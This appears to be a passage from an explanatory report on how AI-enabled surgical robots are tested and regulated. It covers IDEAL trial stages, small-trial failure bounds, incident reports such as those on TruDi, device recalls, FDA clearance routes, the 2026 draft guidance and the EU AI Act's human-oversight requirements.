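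One reply to the critics is to keep the surgeon in control of the instruments. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a system by Marques Marinho and colleagues for repairing a birth defect of the gullet and windpipe in newborns. While the surgeon forms the loop for a stitch, the software restricts the directions in which the instruments can move. Surgeons reported less physical effort and worked faster. They also stayed involved in each movement, which should help them stay attentive and maintain their skills. But shared control gives up the main benefit of autonomy for hospitals without a specialist.

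Training is another option. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend certifying surgeons for each AI tool, with instruction on how it tends to fail and when to override it. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* recommends team briefings before every operation, including a plan for switching to open surgery in an emergency. It also recommends communication training adapted from aviation. Aviation's methods for speaking up and confirming instructions should transfer well, because an operating team also has to coordinate under pressure. They don't teach surgeons to recognise a misidentified duct, which would require practice on examples of the robot's errors.

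### Testing the surgeon and the robot together

Developers could settle much of this dispute by measuring how well surgeons and robots perform as one system. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) provides a useful study design from outside surgery. Operators supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and intervened when they thought it needed help. The researchers prerecorded the robot's actions, so every operator saw the same failures until they intervened. The researchers logged the time of each intervention, then simulated what happened next to see whether the intervention helped.

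A test for the clip-and-cut robot could show surgeons realistic simulations in which it sometimes approaches the wrong duct. Under the zero-failure formula, surgeons would have to catch 59 errors without a miss to show that they catch at least 95% of them. The test could use 59 surgeons, each completing 20 simulations, one of which contains an error. If a single surgeon caught all 59 errors, the result would be weak evidence about her colleagues, because she might be unusually attentive.

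Such a test would probably overestimate how well surgeons catch the robot's errors. People watch more carefully when they expect errors, and errors would be about 17 times as common in the test as in an operating theatre where the robot chooses wrongly in 0.3% of operations. The developer could make errors rarer in the test, but would then need more simulations. The test should also count an intervention as successful only if the surgeon makes it before the blades close and can still finish the operation safely.

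The reasons for missed errors matter as much as their number. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* recommends interviewing operators after a simulated task to find out why they missed something. If the robot overloaded them with information, its designers need to change it. If they lacked the experience to recognise the danger, they need more training. A surgeon who didn't notice the wrong duct because the image was ambiguous would mainly need a better view of the anatomy.

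## Evidence from patients: trials, incident reports and recalls

Evidence from patients comes from planned studies and, once a system is on sale, from reports of what went wrong. A study counts every operation, so it gives a failure rate, but it seldom includes enough patients to reveal rare injuries. Incident reports can come from any hospital that uses the system, but they leave out the operations that went well.

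### Testing a new operation in stages

*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why drug trials are a poor model for testing a new operation. The result of an operation depends heavily on the skill of the surgeon and the team. Developers keep changing the technique and equipment in response to early cases. Many surgeons and patients also have strong preferences, which makes it hard to assign treatments at random.

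The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, therefore divides the evaluation of a new operation into stages. The table lists the purpose of each stage, as described in *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, and shows how it applies to the clip-and-cut robot.

| Stage | Purpose | Clip-and-cut example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Idea | Proof of concept | Fewer than ten patients, all with clearly visible ducts |
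| 2a, Development | Refining the method | A few more selected patients, with changes to the robot between operations |
| 2b, Exploration | Learning | Several hospitals record every case and agree on what a trial should measure |
| 3, Assessment | Comparison | Patients go at random to the robot or to ordinary keyhole surgery |
| 4, Long-term study | Surveillance | A registry follows patients for years |

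*The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024) summarises a version of the IDEAL framework for robots, which an expert group published in *Nature Medicine*. This version adds a stage 0 for preclinical work. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a SAGES white paper, the group recommends that developers of robots with AI first examine the AI components separately, then test them in simulation, and only then in patients. Separate tests are important because patient outcomes will not reveal the robot's errors if a supervising surgeon corrects it every time it chooses the wrong duct.

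A learned policy fits awkwardly into stage 2a because each retraining produces a different version. To calculate a single failure rate from patients in the later stages, the developer would have to freeze the software before those stages begin.

*Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most surgical robots had reached only stages 0 to 2b of the framework, and that only Intuitive's had been fully evaluated, after more than twenty years in use. Newer robots can't have long-term results yet, but the review also quotes the framework's leaders as saying that competition between companies can drive adoption ahead of the evidence.

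*IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy*, an early-stage study of gallbladder surgery, describes how a hospital introduced a teleoperated robot through training on cadavers, pilot operations and systematic data collection. The study mainly covers stages 2a and 2b of the IDEAL framework, although its title could suggest broader coverage. Under "assessment" it lists an interim analysis of the first results, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison with ordinary surgery.

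### Automated bone cutting

Much of the patient evidence on automated cutting comes from knee replacement, where milling robots such as the TSolution One carry out the surgeon's plan. *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* reports that an earlier version, Robodoc, left fewer knees 3 degrees or more off the target alignment than conventional methods did.

Good alignment is associated with longer-lasting implants, but it measures patient benefit only indirectly. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) found little long-term, high-quality evidence that robotic knee replacement works better.

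In July 2025 Monogram Technologies announced that its robot had performed the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. A single operation provides almost no evidence about the failure rate, though Monogram's founder called watching it "the final validation" he needed.

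If none of the full trial's 102 operations has a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate will be 2.9%. Three months is long enough to detect a badly placed cut or an early infection, but usually too short to show whether an implant will loosen.

The US clearance covers less than the Indian trial is testing. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025), which has bought Monogram. Zimmer Biomet calls the system "AI-navigated", but the robot works from a CT scan of a rigid bone. So, as with the milling robots, even a flawless trial would be weak evidence that a learned policy is safe in soft tissue.

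### Dental implants and needles

Dentists use robots to drill into the jaw and place implants at a planned position and angle. *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* covers six patients without teeth, in whom Yakebot, an autonomous robot, placed 36 implants. There were no complications during surgery, and the dentists never had to switch to the conventional method.

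On average, the implant tips were 0.47 mm from their planned positions (standard deviation 0.19 mm). If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one implant in 40 would be off by more than 0.84 mm. For an implant near a nerve, these larger errors matter more than the average. The researchers calculated the deviations with the robot's own planning software, so an independent measurement would make the result more convincing.

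The number of implants also makes the study look larger than it is, because implants in the same mouth share one scan and one alignment of the robot. Six patients without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 39%, whereas 36 independent successes would put it at 8%.

The patients rated the experience at 9.7 out of 10. Their average pain score was 2.2 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so at least one of the six must have had considerable pain.

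Larger studies of dental robots mostly look back through clinic records:

| Study | Patients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Implant Site and Bone Quality on the Accuracy* | 83, with 173 implants | Accuracy by position in the mouth and quality of the bone |
| Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative accuracy analysis of robotic and static guided implant surgery* | 30 with a robot, 30 with a guide | Robot compared with a template that directs the drill |

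These studies did not assign patients at random, so dentists may have chosen the robot for easier or harder cases. The entry criteria can also limit which patients the results apply to. *Accuracy of robot-assisted implant surgery versus freehand placement* included only patients whose jawbone was at least 6.5 mm wide and 10 mm high at the site. These limits make the groups easier to compare, but they exclude the patients with the least room for error.

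In some systems, the dentist and the robot share the work. In *Accuracy of robotic-assisted implant placement in second molars*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that can switch between manual and automatic modes, which helps in the cramped space at the back of the mouth. A trial of such a robot should report how often the dentist took over and why.

The review *Robots at the Chairside* concluded that the studies differ too much in their robots, levels of autonomy and outcome measures for a meaningful combined estimate. Pooling their patients would therefore not give a reliable failure rate for any one robot.

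*Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, 2024) lists a prospective pilot study of Epione, a robot that uses CT images to help doctors insert needles into liver tumours and destroy the tumours with heat. An earlier test of the robot used pig kidneys. Breathing moves the liver and the kidneys, so this task is closer to gallbladder surgery than knee replacement is. But the doctor still handles the robot together with the software, and the target is a tumour marked on a scan.

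Coste and colleagues examined the evidence for ten marketed robots with AI functions, including Epione, the da Vinci and Mako. Only 6 of the 30 studies they analysed took place at more than one hospital. Very few tested the performance or safety of the AI itself, and most of those were preclinical or involved very few patients.

Seven of the ten manufacturers did not explicitly mention AI or machine learning. Without knowing which functions are learned, outside researchers can't design a study to test them.

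### FORTE: thirty patients for a new robot

FORTE, the first clinical study of the Ottava robot, was typical in size for an early trial. Ottava is teleoperated and has four arms built into the operating table. Johnson & Johnson (2026), its maker, reports that surgeons at six US hospitals used it for gastric bypass operations on 30 patients and followed them for 30 days. The study met its main safety and performance goals, and the surgeons completed every operation with the robot. According to MedTech Dive, the device caused no adverse events.

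The study recorded no device-related events in 30 patients, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such events at 9.5%. Even if all 30 operations had been gallbladder removals, and surgeons had injured the bile duct at the teleoperated rate of 0.72%, the chance of seeing no injury would have been 81%. The study had no comparison group, and its lead investigator is a paid consultant for the company.

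FORTE was a reasonable test of whether the robot works in real operating theatres. Five of the six hospitals used rooms, some of them small, where no one had done robotic surgery before. Orlando Health's *FORTE-Safety and Performance of the OTTAVA Robotic System*, a listing from one of the trial sites, shows that patients had to be scheduled for an elective, first-time gastric bypass, so the trial excluded emergencies and repeat operations.

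On 22 July 2026 the FDA authorised Ottava for ten kinds of operation, including gallbladder removal, according to Johnson & Johnson. The application included preclinical tests as well as data from the 30 patients, but nine of the ten operations were not part of FORTE. Extending the results to those nine is easier to justify when a surgeon who knows each operation controls the instruments than when a learned policy trained on only one operation does.

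Ottava automates some movements outside the body. It can put its arms into preset positions and move the table and arms together. The published summary of FORTE doesn't report separately how these functions performed.

### Incident reports on surgical robots

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 such reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, which described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The most common problems included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient and electric sparks from the instruments. These robots were teleoperated, so the analysis is useful for studying mechanical and electrical failures but has no data on learned policies.

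A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 incident reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The count covers all branches of medicine, and many of the reports may concern faults unrelated to the device's AI.

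### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known surgical case in the Reuters investigation is TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. By then TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

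The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

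Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order protects some of the supporting documents.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong.

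The reports deserve serious attention, but they don't establish that AI caused the injuries. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor selects. Most of the alleged injuries, however, involved the location of the instrument. Instrument tracking could have failed without any error in the learned software, or the update could have disrupted the tracking. The number of reports is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

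The two stroke cases are also not independent, because the same surgeon performed both operations. They could share a cause in the software, his equipment, his technique or his choice of patients. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need the instrument positions that the software displayed, the software versions, and scans showing where the instruments actually were.

### Why the number of reports is not a failure rate

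Reports on TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, or roughly ninefold. To see why this doesn't mean that the failure rate rose ninefold, write the number of reports as

R = N × p × s,

where N is the number of uses, p is the probability of a failure in each use, and s is the share of failures that someone reports. The public database gives R but neither N nor s. The table shows the failure rates that would be compatible with 100 reports.

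| Number of uses | Share of failures reported | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |

The possible rates differ by a factor of 100. If hospitals used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold with no change in the failure rate. Advertising can increase use, and a lawsuit can make staff more likely to report. Similarly, a fall in reports may mean only that hospitals have stopped using a product.

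Several people can report the same event, which inflates R. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that they can't establish blame by themselves.

An example from outside surgery shows how hard it is to find the cause of a reported failure. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. The company may be right, but it did not fully explain each incident, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

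Confusion and display faults also matter to a safety argument. An unclear display can lead a surgeon to approve the wrong duct even when the recognition software works perfectly, and a test of the software alone can easily miss this.

Incident reports are most useful for discovering kinds of failure. A single credible report that a robot reversed the labels on two ducts would justify an investigation, even if nobody knew how often this happened. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence, because staff may not notice a failure that causes no immediate harm.

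### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is a correction or withdrawal of a product already on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices of all kinds to the FDA's recall database. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting a recall that covered several devices once for each.

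Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, but the researchers estimate that 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues note that the 43% is about twice the figure reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of the difference may come from the devices' age. If a device was cleared 18 months before the study ended, any recall the study recorded for it must have happened within those 18 months. Many AI devices are new, which raises their share of early recalls even if they are no more prone to early faults than other products. A fairer comparison would follow AI and non-AI devices of the same age.

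The causes of the recalls are more relevant to a surgical robot. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls, delays or loss of function for 44, and physical hazards for 14. A robot that misidentifies a duct makes a diagnostic or measurement error, although with most AI devices a person can check a wrong reading before acting on it.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This association held after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Testing on patients or their data plausibly exposes faults before a product goes on sale. But companies that test thoroughly may also build better products, so requiring a trial would not necessarily reduce recalls by the same amount.

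Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to release products faster. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives hospitals more chances to find a fault.

Recalls have the same problem as incident reports, because a company that looks carefully for faults may recall its products more often than one that doesn't. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so if a developer fixed a dangerous error in a learned policy with such an update, the error would not appear in these figures.

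### Logs, video and registries

Better records could supply the numbers missing from the formula. Researchers can count every use of a robot from its log, find unreported failures on video, and use a registry to follow patients after they leave hospital.

| Record | What it could show for the clip-and-cut robot | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Robot log | Number of operations, software version, forces, alarms and takeovers | A wrong duct, if the software labels it as the right one |
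| Video | Which structure the scissors cut | Events outside the camera's view and late complications |
| Registry | Bile leaks and narrowed ducts, including late ones | Why the injury happened |

None of these records is enough alone. If the robot cuts the main bile duct by mistake, its log may record a cut to the cystic duct with normal force. A surgeon who reviews the video can correct that entry, and the registry shows whether the patient needed reconstructive surgery. Investigators would have to link all three records to the same operation and software version. With such data on TruDi, they could compare the rate of location errors before and after AI was added.

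Some hospitals and manufacturers already use registries to evaluate new robots. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* uses one to evaluate Versius, a British teleoperated robot first used on patients in 2019. A registry can include many surgeons and hospitals at a stage when a randomised trial would be premature. But a registry can't show that the robot caused a difference in outcomes, because surgeons choose which patients to operate on with the robot.

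Even with a complete registry, it takes time to detect an increase in rare injuries. Suppose hospitals investigate the clip-and-cut robot if 2,000 operations produce ten or more duct injuries. At the laparoscopic rate of 0.23%, they would expect between four and five injuries, and the chance of a false alarm would be 2%. If the robot doubled that rate, they would expect about nine injuries, and the chance of an investigation would be only 44%. Lowering the threshold would make them more likely to detect a dangerous robot but would also cause more false alarms.

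Before the robot operates on anyone, developers could also run its recognition software on video of ordinary gallbladder operations and have surgeons check which duct it would have chosen. The test would be most informative if it included operations in which surgeons had injured the duct, because those show the anatomy most likely to mislead the software. It would not test the robot's movements, or how well the software works on images of tissue the robot has handled.

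Once the robot is in use, the registry also has to include operations that the robot started and the surgeon finished by hand. Surgeons are most likely to take over when the anatomy is difficult. If these operations were counted only as manual, the robot's injury rate would appear too low and the surgeons' rate too high.

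## What regulators ask for

Before hospitals can use the clip-and-cut robot routinely, its developer must convince a regulator, or in Europe an independent certification body, that its evidence is good enough. Regulators have decades of experience with robots that a surgeon controls but very little with robots that decide where to cut.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). The class largely determines what a developer has to show. The table, based on Agler's overview, lists the three main routes.

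| Route | Type of device | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually class II, similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Moderate risk at most, with no predicate | That general rules and, where needed, special controls for the new type of device can manage its risks |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Safety and effectiveness in their own right |

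Under the 510(k) test, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In November, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its teleoperated Hugo robot for gallbladder removal by this route. The developer of the clip-and-cut robot could try to name Hugo as its predicate, since both robots operate on the same organ. But Hugo's surgeon chooses which duct to cut, so software that makes this choice raises a safety question that the developer can't answer by comparing the two robots.

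A device that gets through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones, and its special controls apply to them too. For example, according to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, the controls for MIRA, a surgical robot from Virtual Incision, require the developer to show accurate and precise control of the instruments, using data from representative patients. The developer must also report how often surgeons had to switch to open surgery and how often the device caused adverse events. Animal tests must cover the surgical tasks under the expected conditions of use (Innolitics, 2024).

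For an earlier De Novo robot used in hysterectomy, Innolitics' *Hominis Surgical System* lists bench tests of movement accuracy, delay and heat, along with studies in ewes and human cadavers. Tests like these show how well a robot carries out a surgeon's commands. A robot that chooses its own cuts could pass all the bench tests and still cut the wrong structure, such as the main bile duct, because they don't test how it chooses where to cut.

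Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and Agler warns that adding autonomy may move a class II device onto it. The FDA also has an exemption for devices that treat fewer than 8,000 American patients a year, provided the probable benefit outweighs the risk. Devices for gallbladder removal don't qualify because the operation is far too common.

### What the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023

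*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened almost 38,000 FDA records and identified 49 surgical robots. It graded each robot's autonomy and noted whether the robot had clinical test data.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| All | 49 | 19 (39%) |

The share of robots with clinical data rises with autonomy level, but only seven robots were above level 1. The figures also don't show how many patients each study included or what it measured.

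The FDA's choice of route did not follow the level of autonomy. All three level 3 robots (one mills bone, one guides prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles) came through 510(k), the comparative route, while four of the five De Novo robots were at level 1. De Novo is for devices without a predicate, and a robot with little autonomy can still be new enough to lack one. As a result, the existing routes did not automatically give the most autonomous robots the most demanding review.

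Lee and colleagues trace the precedent to 1993, when the FDA cleared AESOP, a robot that positioned the camera, as a class II device. They also warn of "predicate creep". Each device has to resemble only its predicate, so a series of small changes can produce a machine very different from the first. They ask whether a robot without machine learning is a safe predicate for one that uses it.

Requirements tied to autonomy levels would need an agreed scale, but Lee and colleagues' grades differ again from those in other reviews. They put the AquaBeam at level 2 and the bone-milling robot at level 3. They also concede that the level doesn't measure risk, because risk depends on the procedure. For example, a level 2 robot near the main bile duct may be more dangerous than a level 3 robot harvesting hair.

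Only two of the 49 robots, the Senhance and Brainlab's Cirq, had machine learning according to their FDA submissions. Their machine learning functions were limited to camera control, measurements and matching the system's coordinates to the patient. Three others (the ARTAS iX for hair transplants, the CORI for orthopaedics, and Artemis) had machine learning according to their makers' websites, but their FDA summaries did not mention it.

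Lee and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy. The public summaries may leave out details that the FDA reviewed. The companies may use the term loosely in advertising, or they may have added the functions later. In each case, a surgeon who reads only the summary can't tell whether anyone tested the learned part.

### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) set out topics for a workshop on developing and evaluating surgical robots. In September 2026, the agency published a draft of what appears to be its first formal guidance on them. Kelly reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) that the 50-page draft covers system stability, latency, control of instrument movement and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

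Latency is the delay between a command and the instrument's movement. If a surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm/s and the delay is a tenth of a second, the instrument is 5 mm behind. Stability means that the arm settles at the commanded position instead of overshooting or shaking. Tests of both would also be useful for a learned policy, whose commands have to reach the instrument before the tissue moves. These tests don't show whether the policy has recognised the right duct.

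According to Medmarc, the draft covers teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA states that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. A surgeon supervises the clip-and-cut robot but doesn't control its movements, so the exclusion of autonomous robots probably applies to it. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* likewise defines robotically assisted devices as ones that let the surgeon control and move the instruments.

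Agler lists possible ways to reduce the added risks of autonomous functions: bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing. In human factors tests, the intended users work with the device under realistic conditions while observers record their mistakes. For the clip-and-cut robot, these tests would have to include takeovers. The list includes no pass marks or sample sizes.

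Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to change its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that they want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and resolve questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations.

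The request for alignment is reasonable because the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* already makes recommendations on secure design and documentation for devices in general. Two slightly different sets of requirements would add work without necessarily making patients safer. The case for weaker requirements is less convincing because, as the Johner Institute points out, a security flaw has different consequences in a machine that physically interacts with a patient than in an app.

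A developer can reasonably use simulation instead of animals to test an instrument's path through a narrow opening, but live animals are still the better test for bleeding. Regulators could allow for this difference by asking for evidence on each hazard instead of a fixed number of animals.

AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, urged the FDA in a letter of 23 November 2026 to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. A risk-based approach would let a developer skip tests irrelevant to its robot, but a prescriptive list makes it easier for reviewers to compare robots and for a small company to know what it has to do.

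The FDA scheduled a separate workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2–3 December 2026. According to Medmarc, the agenda included terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as to better understand users' experience and exchange ideas. The workshop therefore doesn't set rules for autonomous robots, though it is a step towards them.

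### Approving software changes in advance

A significant change to a device's software normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which would slow down a developer who wants to retrain a learned policy every few months. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

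In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the clip-and-cut robot, a plan might cover retraining on videos from more hospitals. Extending the robot to bowel surgery would change its intended use and fall outside the plan.

A plan that tests new versions on too few cases could let the robot get worse with the FDA's prior approval. Suppose the current version chooses the wrong duct in 0.3% of test cases, and the plan allows a new version if it makes no more than two errors in 500 new cases. A version twice as likely to choose the wrong duct would pass about 42% of the time, while one exactly as good as the current one would fail about 19% of the time. With 5,000 cases and a limit of 20 errors, these figures drop to about 4% and 8%.

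Some manufacturers want the rules on change plans revised. RAPS (2025) reports that AdvaMed and Abbott both asked the FDA to prioritize the subject. AdvaMed wanted the agency to follow the principle of asking for the least burdensome evidence, and to align its guidance on change plans for AI with related documents.

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI devices over their whole life, from design to monitoring after release. According to a notice reproduced by FR Tracker (2025), the draft is neither final nor for implementation. The comment period closed that April. MedTech Dive reports that the final version was on a second-tier list for the 2026 fiscal year, to be published if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it and the final guidance on surgical robots are now among the top priorities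 for the 2027 fiscal year.

According to RAPS, industry groups object that the lifecycle draft concentrates on complex AI and doesn't address simpler systems. This objection is reasonable for surgery, because a program that marks where an instrument left the camera's view shouldn't need the same evidence as one that moves the scissors. But a learned policy that cuts tissue is complex enough to justify detailed requirements.

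Neither a change plan nor the draft settles how to detect declining performance in routine use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (2025) describes the FDA's 2025 request for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in the real world. For the clip-and-cut robot, such a method would have to identify cases where the robot clips or cuts the wrong duct but logs the action as correct.

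### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of model that produces new output such as text or images. The FDA's purpose was to collect comments, which were due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions.

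The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. Whether this includes surgical robots with learned policies is debatable. Some policies generate movements with the same mathematical methods as image generators, and Kim and colleagues' robot also produces instructions in words. But the examples that lawyers cite from the paper seem better suited to a doctor's office than an operating theatre.

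According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA suggests assessing risk by a device's degree of autonomy and the potential harm from an incorrect output. Examples range from a health risk score, which only informs, to software that prescribes medication by itself.

The clip-and-cut robot could have three versions. One outlines the duct on the screen, another proposes a cut and waits for approval, and the third cuts by itself. Autonomy increases from one to the next, but a wrong choice can lead to the same injury in all three. The second axis separates them only if the assessor accounts for the surgeon's chance to catch the error, and studies of automation bias give reason not to assume that she will catch it.

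The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber also wants the framework to inform risk management and the evidence the agency expects. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which have an interest in lighter requirements for low-risk products, but it accepts that greater autonomy and greater potential harm both matter.

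The discussion paper also suggests a competency assessment modelled on the training of doctors. The device would first have to do well on benchmarks outside the clinic, and then its performance would have to be confirmed in clinical use. A surgical trainee similarly takes exams and practises on models before operating under supervision.

The comparison has some merit for surgery. Examiners test a candidate on a sample of cases and then watch the candidate at work. They don't try to write a complete description of what a good surgeon does, and nobody can write one for a learned policy either. A developer could also give the clip-and-cut robot far more cases than any trainee sees, including hundreds of videos with rare anatomy.

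However, an exam for people relies on what examiners already know about people. A trainee who identifies the duct correctly in 50 varied cases will probably also identify it when there is smoke on the lens, or will admit that she can't see. A learned policy with the same score may fail in conditions that no examiner would think to test. A fault in a policy is also present in every robot that runs the same version, so it can endanger more patients than one incompetent surgeon would.

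### The European Union

In the EU, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. According to the Johner Institute, surgical robots fall in class IIb or III, the two highest-risk classes. For these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer has to evaluate clinical data and show that the benefits outweigh the risks, judged against the state of the art.

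The Johner Institute says that a robot with powered moving parts may count as a machine and need an additional risk assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. If the robot contains AI, the AI Act also applies, and AI-based devices in class IIa or higher count as high-risk. For now, the assessment takes place mainly under the Medical Device Regulation.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's proposal applied the later date to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

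Article 14 of the AI Act is the most relevant to the clip-and-cut robot. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

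This last requirement is hard to meet for a robot that has cut halfway through a duct, because neither stopping nor finishing may be safe. Article 14 doesn't specify a reaction time, so a developer could fit a stop button that nobody can press before the blades close. The word "effectively" suggests that such a button wouldn't be enough, but the article doesn't define how to demonstrate effective oversight.

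The Johner Institute argues that mandatory human control could harm patients in an emergency such as sudden bleeding, when an autonomous robot might react faster and more precisely than a surgeon. The institute considers this a grey area, in which the manufacturer must justify either letting the robot act alone or involving a person despite the robot's better performance. There is not yet enough evidence to justify letting any learned surgical policy act alone. The clip-and-cut robot also has little need for speed when it chooses a duct, so pausing for approval would have almost no drawback.

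European rules on software changes are less settled. The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to reassess the safety of the whole system whenever an update affects the robot's control, and warns that a supplier's new AI model can alter its behaviour throughout. The AI Act has a provision similar to the American change plan. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

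### Britain and China

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees which devices companies may sell, while NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which to use. A NICE consultation text lists five robots for soft-tissue surgery that NHS hospitals can use on the condition that specified evidence is collected during their use. The five are two da Vinci products, Hugo, Senhance and Versius, and all are teleoperated. The text excludes prostate removal, for which robots are already established practice in the NHS.

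China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, has a special review route for innovative devices. City News Service's *AI and Robotics Transform the Future of Healthcare* reports that the da Vinci 5, a teleoperated robot that measures forces on the tissue, entered this route and is under review. The regulator admits devices to the route for being innovative, so admission shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

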